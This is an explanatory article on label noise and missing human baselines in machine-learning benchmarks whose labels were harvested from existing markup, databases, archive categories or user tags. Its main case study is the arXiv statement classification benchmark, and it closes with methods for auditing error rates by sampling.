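# Label noise and missing human baselines in benchmarks built from unannotated text

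## A benchmark made from documents nobody labelled

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with recorded answers that researchers use to compare systems. In text classification, each item is a passage and each answer is a label naming the passage's category. People usually assign the labels by reading every passage and following written instructions. Because this is slow, the makers of very large benchmarks often use harvested labels instead. These are labels taken by rule from something already in or attached to the documents, such as a section heading, an archive's filing category or a match with a database.

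Harvesting yields millions of labels at little cost, but nobody checks whether each one fits its passage. The dataset therefore contains an unknown amount of label noise, which is disagreement between its labels and those that careful judges following written criteria would give. Often there is also no human baseline, which is a measured score of people doing the same task on the same inputs under stated conditions. Readers therefore have little to compare a score on such a benchmark with.

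The arXiv statement benchmark is a good case to study because its makers acknowledged both its label noise and its lack of a human baseline. Deyan Ginev, of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, and Bruce Miller, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, released it in 2019. Ginev and Miller (2019) reported in *Scientific Statement Classification over arXiv.org* that their best model reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

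### From markup to labels

arXiv is an online archive where researchers post their papers, and it held over 1.5 million submissions at the time. Most authors there write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An author who wants to state a theorem types `\begin{theorem}` before it and `\end{theorem}` after it, and the software prints the heading and the number. Such a pair of commands makes an environment. Its purpose is to produce a tidy page, but it also leaves a category name attached to a piece of text.

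Ginev and Miller started from 1.2 million papers that an earlier project, arXMLiv, had converted from LaTeX to HTML. Authors can invent their own environment names, and the corpus contained 20,000 of them. Ginev and Miller kept the 500 most frequent, which covered 98% of the marked paragraphs, and mapped each to a standard label, such as *theorem* for `mainthm`. This gave 44 classes. They added 12 section headings, such as "Introduction", for a total of 50 distinct labels across the two lists. They ignored theorems whose authors had typed "Theorem 4.1" in bold instead of using an environment, because finding those would have taken guesswork and added noise.

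From each environment or section, they kept only the first paragraph after the heading, treating a paragraph as continuing through any displayed equations. Software then put the text in lower case, removed the punctuation, replaced citations and numbers with placeholder words, and spelled out each formula as a string of symbol names. SIGMathLing, the interest group that hosts the dataset, gives a sample item that begins "a directed quantum turing automaton is a quadruple". Few readers would dispute its label, *definition*.

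The final dataset contained 10,555,689 paragraphs, about 13% of all the paragraphs in the corpus. One filter had removed text that a language detector did not identify as English, and another had removed paragraphs with traces of conversion errors. Neither filter compared the text with its label.

Researchers still collect mathematics from arXiv in this way. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes a search tool built on 9.2 million theorems from arXiv papers, and the parser in *TheoremGraph* (2026) gathered over 11.7 million theorem-like statements from LaTeX source. Both depend on authors using the environments as their names suggest, although neither is a classification benchmark.

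### From counts to an F1 score

Ginev and Miller split the data 80/20 into a training set and a test set. A model learns from the paragraphs and labels in the training set. The test set serves only for scoring; the model receives the paragraphs, and a program compares its answers with the labels. For the final task, Ginev and Miller dropped 25 of the 50 labels, which were rare or which their model recognized only erratically. They reduced the other 25 to 13 classes by merging labels that the model confused. That left 10.4 million paragraphs, 2.1 million of them in the test set.

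Suppose a much smaller test set of 100 paragraphs with three classes, and a model that gives these answers:

| Label in the dataset | Model answers *proposition* | Model answers *proof* | Model answers *example* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *proposition* | 55 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| *proof* | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| *example* | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 31 | 6 | 100 |

Precision for a class is the share of the model's answers of that class that match the dataset. The model answered *example* six times and matched the label four times, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the paragraphs carrying a label that the model found. Ten paragraphs carry the label *example* and the model found four, so recall is 0.40. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower figure:

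F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This calculation gives 0.50 for *example*, 0.89 for *proposition* and 0.89 for *proof*. These figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels, and they measure correctness only if the labels are correct.

The same answers can get different overall scores depending on how the three classes are averaged. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, here 0.76, so a class of ten paragraphs counts as much as a class of sixty. Micro F1 pools the counts from all classes before computing precision and recall. When every paragraph has exactly one label, each wrong answer counts once against the precision of the class the model chose and once against the recall of the class given in the dataset. Pooled precision and recall are therefore equal, and *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) shows that micro F1 is then the same as accuracy,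 which here is 86 matches out of 100, or 0.86.

Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found two formulas in use under that name. One averages the class F1 scores, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. For the table above, the second formula gives 0.77, which is very close to the result of the first, but they show that the gap can reach 0.5.

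Ginev and Miller do not specify which F1 they report, but their simplest baseline shows that it is not macro F1. A model that always answers *proposition* scores 0.388 in their results. This matches the model's accuracy, since *proposition*, the largest class, has 4,060,029 paragraphs, or just under 39% of the total. The model's macro F1 would be about 0.04, because it scores zero on the other twelve classes. Mishra, Gauquier and Senellart (2023), in *Modular Multimodal Machine Learning for Extraction of Theorems and Proofs*, show the same contrast for a related task with three classes, where always choosing the most common class gives 59.41% accuracy and a mean F1 of only 24.85%.

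If Ginev and Miller used one measure throughout, their 0.91 is a micro F1, meaning that the best model matched the dataset's label on 91% of test paragraphs. The two largest classes, *proposition* and *proof*, hold 59% of the paragraphs and so dominate the result. *Keywords* has 1,565 paragraphs in all, and a model that got them all wrong would lower its score by less than 0.0002.

### A record from 2019

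The benchmark's makers set the first state of the art, or best published result, on the arXiv statements by training a series of models. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored 0.77 when it received the words as numerical vectors. A small neural network scored 0.83, and a hierarchical attention network, which is designed for whole documents, scored 0.89. A BiLSTM encoder-decoder, a recurrent network that reads the paragraph word by word in both directions, scored 0.91. A version retrained with all formulas deleted from the text still scored 0.90.

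Some classes were much easier than others. The logistic regression already recognized *acknowledgement* perfectly, which Ginev and Miller attribute to its emotive language and narrow purpose. *Example* gave mixed results even with the best model.

Transformer networks have since replaced recurrent ones in most work on language, so 0.91 does not indicate what a current system would score. Ginev and Miller hoped that others would soon beat that score.

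### The warning that came with the score

Ginev and Miller acknowledged that "arXiv was never intended to be used for supervised learning tasks", in which models are trained on labelled examples. Because nobody marked up the samples for that purpose, the dataset contains "unaccounted noise, as well as conflicting counter-examples". They observed abstracts that begin with a list of keywords and conclusions that begin with an acknowledgement, but did not count how often either occurs.

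Both *keywords* and *acknowledgement* are classes in the benchmark, so these cases directly affect the score. If the first paragraph of a section headed "Conclusion" thanks a funding agency, its harvested label is *conclusion*. A model that correctly classifies the paragraph as *acknowledgement* loses a point, while one that has learned to predict *conclusion* gains one.

Ginev and Miller traced the trouble to the difference between writing a paragraph and classifying it. An author who types `\begin{definition}` may spend a paragraph setting up notation before defining anything. A judge who sees only that paragraph has to classify it without knowing what the author meant to do next. Ginev and Miller doubted whether a person could do this accurately.

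"Correct" can mean two things. If the task is to guess which heading the author chose, that heading is correct by definition, and errors can come only from converting the documents or mapping heading names to classes. If the task is to recognize a paragraph's function, the heading is evidence and sometimes misleading. The second meaning fits the stated aim of classifying scientific statements, and it is the one under which label noise makes sense. But it requires written criteria for each class, which a harvested dataset lacks.

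Ginev and Miller temper the warning by saying that a high F1 on so large a dataset gave them "some confidence of data quality". This deserves some weight, since a model could not have learned labels assigned at random. But a high score shows only that the labels are predictable from the text, which would also be true if thousands of authors misused a heading in the same way.

They also wrote that they lacked the capacity for a real human evaluation, which would have set a natural "best" score that "would certainly be less than a perfect score". That remark mixes two quantities, the label ceiling and the human baseline. The label ceiling is the score that a system answering every item correctly would get against the dataset's own labels. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, such a system matches 95 and its micro F1 is 0.95. A human baseline also includes people's own mistakes, so it may be well below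 the ceiling. A model can score above the ceiling by reproducing wrong labels. The label ceiling and the human baseline are both missing for the arXiv statements.

Reporting standards have since begun to expect an explanation when there is no human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. A report without a human baseline must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. Ginev and Miller had explained why they had no human baseline six years before this standard appeared.

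### The human score is still missing

No one appears to have supplied the missing human baseline. Ginev and Miller (2020) repeated the 0.91 and the warning in the conference version, and still listed a human benchmark score under future work. SIGMathLing announced the statement dataset in August 2019 and a newer version of the underlying corpus in January 2021, but neither notice included a human result. Restricted access may be part of the reason. Users must join the group and sign a non-disclosure agreement, because most arXiv authors gave distribution rights only to arXiv. Mishra and colleagues complain that these terms prevent free use for research.

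In their own study, they sorted every paragraph of a paper, not only the first in each environment, into theorem, proof or ordinary text, and reached 88% accuracy. They consider the first-paragraph task much simpler, since the first word usually reveals the label. They wrote that it was unsurprising their models fell short of near-perfect results, because the task can be hard even for a human. It may well be, but they didn't test how accurately humans do it.

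The closest measurement of human agreement comes from another dataset. In *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers*, Verdi, Dalsgaard and Sinatra (2026) labelled the sections of millions of papers using a rule based mainly on headings, then recruited 32 people with advanced degrees to label a random sample of 100 papers, with at least three people per paper. The annotators were unanimous on 57.5% of 1,213 items, and a majority agreed on 88.5%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61. These annotators saw headings and surrounding text, which the arXiv task withholds, and chose among different categories, so the figures can't be converted into an expected F1 for the arXiv statements. But they give reason to doubt that educated readers would agree with one another on nearly every paragraph,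 let alone with the markup.

In the same study, the majority human label matched the rule's label for 86% of the sections the rule labelled *methods* and 67% of those it labelled *introduction*. Verdi and colleagues' rule also applies a heading's label to the unlabelled sections after it. Ginev and Miller's rule does not, so the arXiv statements probably contain fewer errors, though they would have to be counted to know how many fewer.

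### What 0.91 leaves open

On 2.1 million test paragraphs, a score of 0.91 means that the model matched the label on roughly 1.9 million and differed from it on 190,000. The score alone does not show how many of the mismatches are the model's mistakes and how many are labels that the text does not support. It also does not show how often the model matched a wrong label, or whether it learned to do so from the same error in the training set.

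Answering those questions requires knowing whether the wrong labels came from the author's choice of heading, the mapping of environment names, or the decision to keep only the first paragraph. It also matters whether identical or equivalent paragraphs carry different labels, because then no system that reads only the paragraph can match them all. A human baseline is needed too, showing how a mathematician would score on the same lower-case paragraphs with punctuation removed and formulas spelled out. Until someone measures this, a later model that scores 0.93 might be better at recognizing scientific statements, or only better at guessing which environment names authors type.

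## Tracing each label to its source

To check a harvested label, an auditor first writes down the rule that produced it, in enough detail for someone else to apply the rule to a new document, and then the assumption that makes the rule's output an answer to the task. Papers that introduce a dataset usually describe the rule but often don't state the assumption. The auditor can recover it by asking what would have to be true for every label to be correct.

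### Headings that authors chose

The rule behind the arXiv statements has four steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Step | Assumption | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name of the environment or section | The name describes what the text does | An author puts a passing comment in a theorem environment |
| Map the name to a standard label | Authors use the same name for the same thing | One author's `claim` is a main result, another's is a step in a proof |
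| Keep only the first paragraph | The opening does the job of the whole | A definition opens with a paragraph of notation |
| Merge labels into 13 classes | The merged labels mean the same for the task | An open conjecture and a proved theorem both become *proposition* |

Ginev and Miller tested part of the first assumption by verifying that authors who create an environment with LaTeX's `\newtheorem` command intend to set off a distinct statement under a heading. This is weaker than verifying that the heading describes the paragraph below it.

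Suppose an author begins a definition environment with "Let V be a finite-dimensional vector space over a field k, and write V* for its dual", then defines a new kind of map in the next paragraph. The rule keeps the first paragraph, labels it *definition* and discards the second, which contains the actual definition. The author used the environment correctly, so the error comes entirely from the third step.

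### Facts matched from a database

Distant supervision means labelling text automatically by matching it to facts in a database. Researchers use it mostly for relation extraction, the task of finding facts, such as where a person was born, in text. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) matched Wikipedia articles with Freebase, a free online database that drew much of its content from tables in Wikipedia. If a sentence named two things that Freebase linked by some relation, it became a training example of that relation.

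The assumption is that a sentence naming two related things probably expresses the relation between them. Mintz and colleagues gave two examples. "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" indicates that Virginia contains Richmond. "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" gets the same kind of label because Freebase records that France contains Nantes, but the sentence is about a royal decree and doesn't give the city's location.

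In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) measured how often the assumption fails. For each of three relations, they took 100 sentences that named a pair linked by that relation in Freebase and judged whether each sentence expressed it. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the sentences for nationality, 35% for place of birth and 20% for one place containing another did not express the relation, an average of 31%. On Wikipedia the rates were 20%, 20% and 10%, which average 17%, although the paper's text gives 13%.

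Riedel and colleagues attribute the difference to each source's purpose. An encyclopedia article about a person usually gives the person's nationality. A newspaper names people together with their countries because something happened there, and seldom needs to mention citizenship. The same rule and database can therefore produce about twice as many wrong labels on one collection of text as on another.

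They also proposed a weaker assumption, that at least one of the sentences naming a linked pair expresses the relation. Freebase records Roger McNamee as a founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners. One newspaper sentence reports that McNamee founded the firm, while another only calls him "a managing director at Elevation Partners". Under the weaker assumption, the label *founded* applies to the pair of names, not to every sentence that contains them. A model trained this way reached 91% precision on its 1,000 most confident answers, compared with 87% under the original assumption. Because a label can be correct for a pair of names but wrong for a particular sentence, an auditor has to record which of the two it applies to.

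### Categories that archives and hospitals assigned

Archivists and administrators sort documents to help people find them or process payments. Anyone who reuses their categories as benchmark labels assumes that they sorted by features a reader would see on the page.

RVL-CDIP, a widely used benchmark for classifying scanned documents, has 400,000 pages in 16 categories such as *letter*, *memo* and *invoice*. The pages come from about seven million documents made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that the benchmark's makers had never published definitions of the categories. Nobody had documented who labeled the pages either, though the evidence points to staff at the library that hosted the collection.

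Larson and Leach had to write the missing criteria themselves. They read 1,000 pages from each category, described what they found, and revised the descriptions while reviewing the whole collection. For example, the archive had filed some scanned bank checks under *budget* and others under *invoice*, and either makes sense. Checks made up 8.8% of the *budget* pages they reviewed and 3.8% of the *invoice* pages, so they assigned all checks to *budget*. Because of that decision, a check filed under *invoice* now counts as an error, whatever the original filer's reason. Part of the overall error rate of about 10.5% likewise depends on criteria written after the pages were labeled.

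Hospital billing codes raise a similar problem. Hospitals attach standard diagnosis codes to a patient's stay to claim payment, and researchers can use the codes as labels for the doctors' notes. This assumes that the codes cover every condition in the notes and no others. A discharge summary, the note a doctor writes when a patient leaves, might describe a hip fracture and mention long-standing asthma. If the coder recorded only the fracture, a system that also answers *asthma* is marked wrong even though the note supports that answer. The coder might also have correctly recorded kidney disease from a laboratory report that the benchmark doesn't include, in which case a system is marked wrong for omitting a condition that the notes don't mention.

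### Tags that writers added

Some Reddit users label their own sarcasm by typing "/s" at the end of a comment. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) used this tag to label 533 million comments, about 1.3 million of which carried it. The method assumes that people type the tag whenever they are being sarcastic, and only then.

The first half of the assumption holds well. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 tagged comments and judged only 1% of the labels wrong. The exceptions include comments about the tag itself, such as "you forgot the /s". On Twitter, writers also work hashtags into their sentences. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) gives the example "#sarcasm annoys me!", which a rule based on the hashtag would label sarcastic.

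The second half, that untagged comments are not sarcastic, is much weaker. Some users don't know the convention, and others think their sarcasm is too obvious to need a tag. Khodak and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by keeping only comments from people who had already used the tag by the month of the comment. They also dropped all replies to sarcastic comments, because people who join in a joke rarely mark their replies. Even so, they found sarcasm in 2% of the 500 untagged comments they checked.

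About 2% of the untagged comments were sarcastic, while tagged comments made up only 0.25% of the corpus. Among 10,000 comments, about 25 would carry the tag and another 200 would be sarcastic without it. The tag therefore marks about 11% of all sarcastic comments, and *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) gives the same figure. The 2% estimate is rough because it comes from only ten sarcastic comments in a sample of 500. If it is right, a perfect sarcasm detector run on the raw corpus would be marked wrong on about eight of every nine comments it flagged.

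The tagged comments may also not be typical of sarcastic comments. If people add the tag mainly when readers might otherwise miss the sarcasm, the labelled examples leave out the most obvious kind.

### Labels inherited from a publisher

Labeling a publisher once and giving that label to everything it prints takes even less work. The organizers of a 2019 competition on hyperpartisan news, which takes an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint, labeled 754,000 articles this way. *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes how they combined two lists of publishers' political bias, one by journalists at BuzzFeed and the other by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed the nine publishers on which the lists disagreed and collected articles from 383 others.

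*DpgMedia2019* (2019), which describes a Dutch dataset built on the same principle, states the assumption that partisan publishers print more partisan articles than other publishers do, and that the labels therefore contain more information than noise, even though some are wrong. This claim is about averages, but a test set is used to score predictions on individual articles.

Kiesel and colleagues reproduce an article headed "They're crumbling" as an example of news that is not hyperpartisan. It recommends a newspaper essay about poorly maintained dams. Under the publisher rule, the same text would be labelled hyperpartisan if the two lists changed their rating of the website.

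Kiesel and colleagues also had people label 1,273 articles one by one, with three annotators for each. The teams ranked very differently on the two sets of labels. The team that came first on the hand-labelled test articles came eighth on the publisher-labelled ones. Another team, which had tuned its system to the publisher labels, came first on those and 27th on the hand-labelled articles. The rankings differed partly because most teams concentrated on the hand-labelled set.

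The organizers suspect that the publisher rule mislabels the most informative articles, such as a balanced report on a hyperpartisan site. These articles would teach a model to tell one-sided writing from a publisher's house style. The organizers kept the test set's publishers out of the training set so that models couldn't score well by recognizing particular publishers.

That precaution is impossible when each class has only one publisher. *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (Misra, 2022) contains about 28,000 headlines, labeled sarcastic if they came from the satirical site *The Onion* and non-sarcastic if they came from *HuffPost*. Misra chose these sources to avoid the noise in hashtag labels. But a model that had learned only to recognize *The Onion*'s style would get a perfect score.

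### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these datasets fall into four kinds. An audit should count them separately, because each needs a different repair.

| Failure | Example | Result for a correct system | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A memo filed as *letter* | Answers *memo* and loses a point | Replace the label |
| Missing label | A sarcastic comment without "/s" | Answers *sarcastic* and loses a point | Search the unmarked items |
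| No correct label in the set | A page reading "image not available online", filed as *advertisement* | Has no correct answer to give | Remove the item or add a class |
| Several correct labels where one is allowed | A questionnaire with boxes to fill in, which is also a *form* | Gains or loses a point depending on which label the archive used | Accept every correct label |

In all four cases, a system that has learned the patterns in the source can gain a point where a correct system loses one, as with the arXiv conclusions that open with thanks.

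Larson and Leach used three of these categories for the tobacco pages, calling them *wrong*, *unknown* and *mixed*. They didn't need a category for missing labels because every page had a label. Many of the wrong labels repeated the same mistake, and 84% of the *letter* pages they relabelled were memos. They also found the wording of the placeholder page in the table on 494 pages, 375 of them labelled *advertisement*. No label in the set fits these pages, so relabelling can't fix them.

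Written criteria can prevent some cases of the fourth kind. A handwritten letter could be labeled *handwritten* or *letter*, but the archive nearly always used *handwritten*, so Larson and Leach made that the rule. The arXiv statements have no such rule for an abstract that opens with a list of keywords, so a careful reader could defend either *abstract* or *keywords*.

### Why absence is the weakest evidence

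A positive label usually comes from something a person did, such as an author typing a heading, an editor entering a fact or a clerk filing a page. A negative label often means only that nobody did so. The item may really be negative, but it may also be that nobody looked at it, or that the person who could have marked it saw no need.

The invented sentence "Clara Lindqvist, daughter of the painter Erik Lindqvist, opened the exhibition" clearly states that Erik is Clara's parent. But if the database has no entry linking the two people, distant supervision labels the sentence as expressing no relation, and a system that correctly answers *parent* is marked wrong. This is more likely to happen with obscure people, because databases cover well-known people best.

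Mintz and colleagues built their negative training examples from pairs of names that Freebase did not link. They acknowledged that some of these pairs were related, but expected the effect on training to be small. The effect on testing can be large because unlinked pairs are common. In their test data, 98.7% of the pairs had none of the 102 relations in Freebase, so only 13 in every 1,000 had a recorded relation. If just 1% of the other 987 were related, about ten labels would be missing for every 13 recorded.

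Mintz and colleagues' system found facts that Freebase lacked, including that Fyodor Kamensky died in Clearwater. An automatic comparison with Freebase would count these as mistakes, so the researchers also paid people to judge samples of the system's answers.

Later work found many missing labels in NYT10, a benchmark that matches Freebase with the *New York Times*. For *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021), annotators read every test sentence that had a relation label, plus the unlabelled sentences that a model rated most likely to express one. The automatic labels covered only 33.9% of the facts the annotators found. The true share is probably lower, since nobody read the remaining unlabelled sentences.

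The same pattern appears when software uses databases to label the names of people, places and organizations. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compares several ways of labelling the same news articles. With database matching, 65% of the errors were names the software missed, which the paper attributes to the databases' limited coverage. Expert annotators made far fewer errors, and only 10% of those were missed names.

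Some datasets do not treat absence as evidence for a label. *Manual Evaluation Matters* also examines Wiki20, a relation benchmark whose negative examples are pairs that the database links by a relation outside the benchmark's list, so each negative is based on a recorded fact. The arXiv statement dataset leaves out every paragraph that the rule did not select, so a theorem with a hand-typed heading is excluded rather than labeled a non-theorem.

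### Meaning to write a definition

Ginev and Miller distinguish between starting a paragraph as a definition and labelling a finished one. Even when authors use every heading with care, they answer a different question from annotators, and they also know what comes next.

An annotator compares the paragraph with all 13 classes and picks the best fit. An author who types `\begin{definition}` is planning part of the paper and may never consider whether the first paragraph of that part would fit better under *remark*.

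The difference matters most where a label depends on a statement's role in the paper. Mathematicians usually call a result a lemma if its main use is to help prove something else, so the same sentence can be a lemma in one paper and a theorem in another. Ginev and Miller found that their model often confused these two labels and seven related ones, and they merged all nine into *proposition*. This merge, the other merges and the removal of 25 labels together raised the same model's F1 from 0.67 to 0.91.

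Merging *lemma* with *theorem* is reasonable if people cannot tell them apart from the text alone. But a model can also confuse labels that a mathematician could tell apart. Asking people to label a sample with the original classes would show which is the case for each merge.

### The case for harvesting

Outside annotators are at a disadvantage when the task is to identify what the writer intended. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to submit their own sarcastic and non-sarcastic tweets and to explain the sarcastic ones. One sarcastic tweet began "Thank @user for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings!" Its writer explained that the author at a book signing had berated them and accused them of lying about their travel plans. Nothing in the tweet reveals this, so a stranger could easily take it as sincere thanks. Three outside annotators labelled each tweet, and their majority choice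 matched the writers' own labels with an F1 of only 0.616.

Oprea and Magdy collected these labels by survey, but a tag the writer adds when posting is also evidence of what the writer intended. *Reactive Supervision* (2020) draws the same distinction, noting that tags capture the sarcasm writers intended, while outside annotators can record only what they perceive.

When annotators disagree with a hashtag label, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Oprea and Magdy found that annotators in an earlier dataset, who saw tweets with the sarcasm hashtags removed, had called 58% of the tagged tweets non-sarcastic. They took this as a reason to doubt that annotators can recover what writers meant. It could equally mean that many writers used the hashtag for something else. The figure alone doesn't show which labels were better, which also depends on whether the task is to detect what writers intended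 or what readers understand.

Harvesting also produces larger datasets with less work. Mintz and colleagues had 1.8 million Freebase facts to match, while the hand-labelled collection they compared with their own contained about 17,000 examples of relations. Seven volunteers needed about two years to check the 400,000 tobacco pages. At that pace, checking the arXiv test set would take more than ten years, and the whole dataset more than fifty.

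A large training set can also make up for some label errors. Mintz and colleagues' system pooled the evidence from all the sentences that named a pair, so one misleading sentence had little influence. This works when errors are scattered, but not when thousands of documents share the same error. It also does not help with a test set, where every wrong label affects the score directly.

Some researchers therefore refuse to use harvested labels for testing. In *KOBEST*, a set of Korean language tests, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that review scores and news categories provide labels quickly, but warn that errors in these labels can raise or lower a model's score. They had people write and label every item. Their five test sets contain 397 to 1,404 items each.

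The hyperpartisan news competition used publisher labels for most of the training data and hand labels for the main test. The organizers, Kiesel and colleagues, had expected the size of the publisher-labelled set to outweigh its noise. But the winning team found no way to benefit from that set, and the organizers concluded that labelling more articles individually might be a better use of effort.

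## Counting the errors in a sample

Tracing a label to its source shows what kinds of error to expect, but not how many there are. A random sample can give a good estimate of that number if the judges follow written criteria and the auditor reports how far off the estimate could be.

### Running an audit

An audit begins with written criteria for what belongs in each class and where borderline cases go. For the arXiv statements, the criteria would have to cover how to label a first paragraph that only introduces notation, and whether an abstract that opens with keywords can count as both *abstract* and *keywords*. A trial on a few dozen paragraphs outside the sample will show where the wording is unclear. The auditor then finalizes the wording before labeling the sample, because changing a rule halfway through means judging two parts of the sample by different standards.

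The auditor next draws items at random within each class, so that the sample includes enough items from small classes. Taking the first items is riskier. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks for translating English sentences into formal logic. For MALLS they checked the first 100 test items, because nobody had documented how the items were ordered. The order may not have biased the sample, but a random draw would have ruled that out.

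Where possible, the judges should not see the existing label, because a judge who is asked "Is this a definition?" may be inclined to agree. It is safer to show the paragraph alone and ask which of the 13 classes it belongs to, also offering "none", "more than one" and "unsure". The judges can read the paragraph as the author typeset it, even though the models receive a stripped version, because the aim is to establish the right label, not to test the judges.

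Two judges review each item separately, then either discuss their disagreements until they agree or have a third person settle them. The resulting adjudicated label serves as the best available truth. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about whether the recorded formula was correct for 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items. With a single reviewer, the verdict on those items would have depended on which person read them.

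Auditors usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is high when errors are rare. Two judges who each accept 90% of the labels at random will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82%. If two real judges with the same acceptance rate agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

Judges can agree and still miss errors. Mixing in control items whose correct label is known gives an estimate of how many they miss. Guo (2026) did this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* when auditing sets of photographs and drawings. Among the control items, Guo's one volunteer never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones. In one part of the audit, the volunteer judged 41% of the labels wrong. Dividing by 10/14, the share of wrong control labels the volunteer caught, raises the estimate to 57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 40%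 to 90%, because 14 wrong labels are too few to measure the volunteer's miss rate precisely.

### How many items to check

Suppose the judges find 42 wrong labels in a simple random sample of 400. The estimated error rate, p, is 42/400, or 10.5%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, depends on p and the sample size n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.105 × 0.895 / 400) = 0.0153

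A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 3 percentage points here. The auditor would report 10.5%, with an interval from 7.5% to 13.5%.

The same formula gives the sample size needed for a chosen margin. For an error rate near 10.5%:

| Margin | Items to check |
|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 145 |
| ± 3 points | about 400 |
| ± 1 point | about 3,600 |
| ± 0.5 points | about 14,400 |

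Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The margin hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so a sample of 400 paragraphs gives about as precise an estimate of the error rate for the 2.1 million arXiv test paragraphs as it would for a test set of 40,000.

Estimating error rates for single classes requires a larger sample. If 400 items were spread evenly over 13 classes, each class would have about 31. Three wrong labels among 31 would give a rate of about 10%, but the formula above would put the lower end of the interval below zero. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, runs from about 3% to 25%. If two judges each checked 400 paragraphs from each of the 13 arXiv classes, they would do 10,400 readings, or 5,200 for each judge. At a minute per reading, each judge would need a little over two weeks of full-time work.

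When judges check the same number of items from classes of different sizes, the overall error estimate needs to weight each class by its share of the dataset. Suppose *proposition* makes up 60% of a dataset, *proof* 30% and *example* 10%, and judges find 5, 4 and 30 wrong labels in samples of 100 from each. The unweighted error rate is 39 out of 300, or 13%. Weighting by class size gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.2%, which is the better estimate for the whole dataset.

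Taking equal samples from each class can also make the overall estimate less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar problem, estimating a language model's accuracy from 200 checked answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal samples from each group and 2.46 points with samples proportional to group size. An auditor who needs only the overall rate should therefore usually sample in proportion to class size.

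These intervals also assume that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks the error rate after every 50 items and stops when it seems low will tend to report too low a figure. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) describe intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. They tested these intervals on species records from Kenya. They warn that generic methods with this guarantee can require too many expert reviews to be practical, and they reduce the number by choosing the most informative records to check next.

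### Reading all 400,000 pages

Errors in the tobacco pages of RVL-CDIP have been counted both in a sample and in full. In October 2026, Larson and Leach reported the results of checking every label. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking pages against the team's new criteria, in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria for its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

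The annotators therefore knew the existing label, which may have encouraged them to accept it. The lead also reviewed every false alarm but only some of the missed errors. Both would tend to make the error count too low. On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the annotators' kappa was 0.74, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. That sample did not include *budget* or *invoice*, which had the second- and third-highest error rates.

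Overall, 10.5% of the labels were erroneous. Of all pages, 5.17% fit no category, 3.84% belonged in a different one and 1.49% fit several. Another 0.98% remained unsure, and counting those as errors gives 11.5%. The rates for individual categories ranged from 1.5% to 31.3%:

| Category | Fits no category | Wrong category | Fits several | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *letter* | 15.32% | 15.51% | 0.42% | 31.26% |
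| *budget* | 4.93% | 8.48% | 3.94% | 17.35% |
| *invoice* | 5.83% | 8.52% | 0.60% | 14.94% |
| *form* | 4.54% | 3.60% | 6.10% | 14.25% |
| *memo* | 3.11% | 1.72% | 1.12% | 5.96% |
| *resume* | 1.47% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 1.48% |

The errors also went mostly in one direction. The team moved 3,253 pages from *letter* to *memo* but only 92 from *memo* to *letter*. If people had confused the two categories at random, the numbers would have been much closer.

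The team's earlier study, published in 2023, sampled 1,000 training pages from each of the 16 categories. It found errors in 8.1% of them, plus 1.7% that fit several categories. The full count of the training pages found errors in 8.97%, or 10.45% including pages that fit several categories. The sample estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points too low, which is more than their margin of error of about 0.4 points.

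Larson and Leach suggest two reasons. People who read a whole category see more pages near its boundaries and may come to judge them differently. Some inconsistencies are also visible only across many pages. Press releases, for example, appear under both *news article* and *presentation*, and it took a long time to notice that they are more common under *presentation*.

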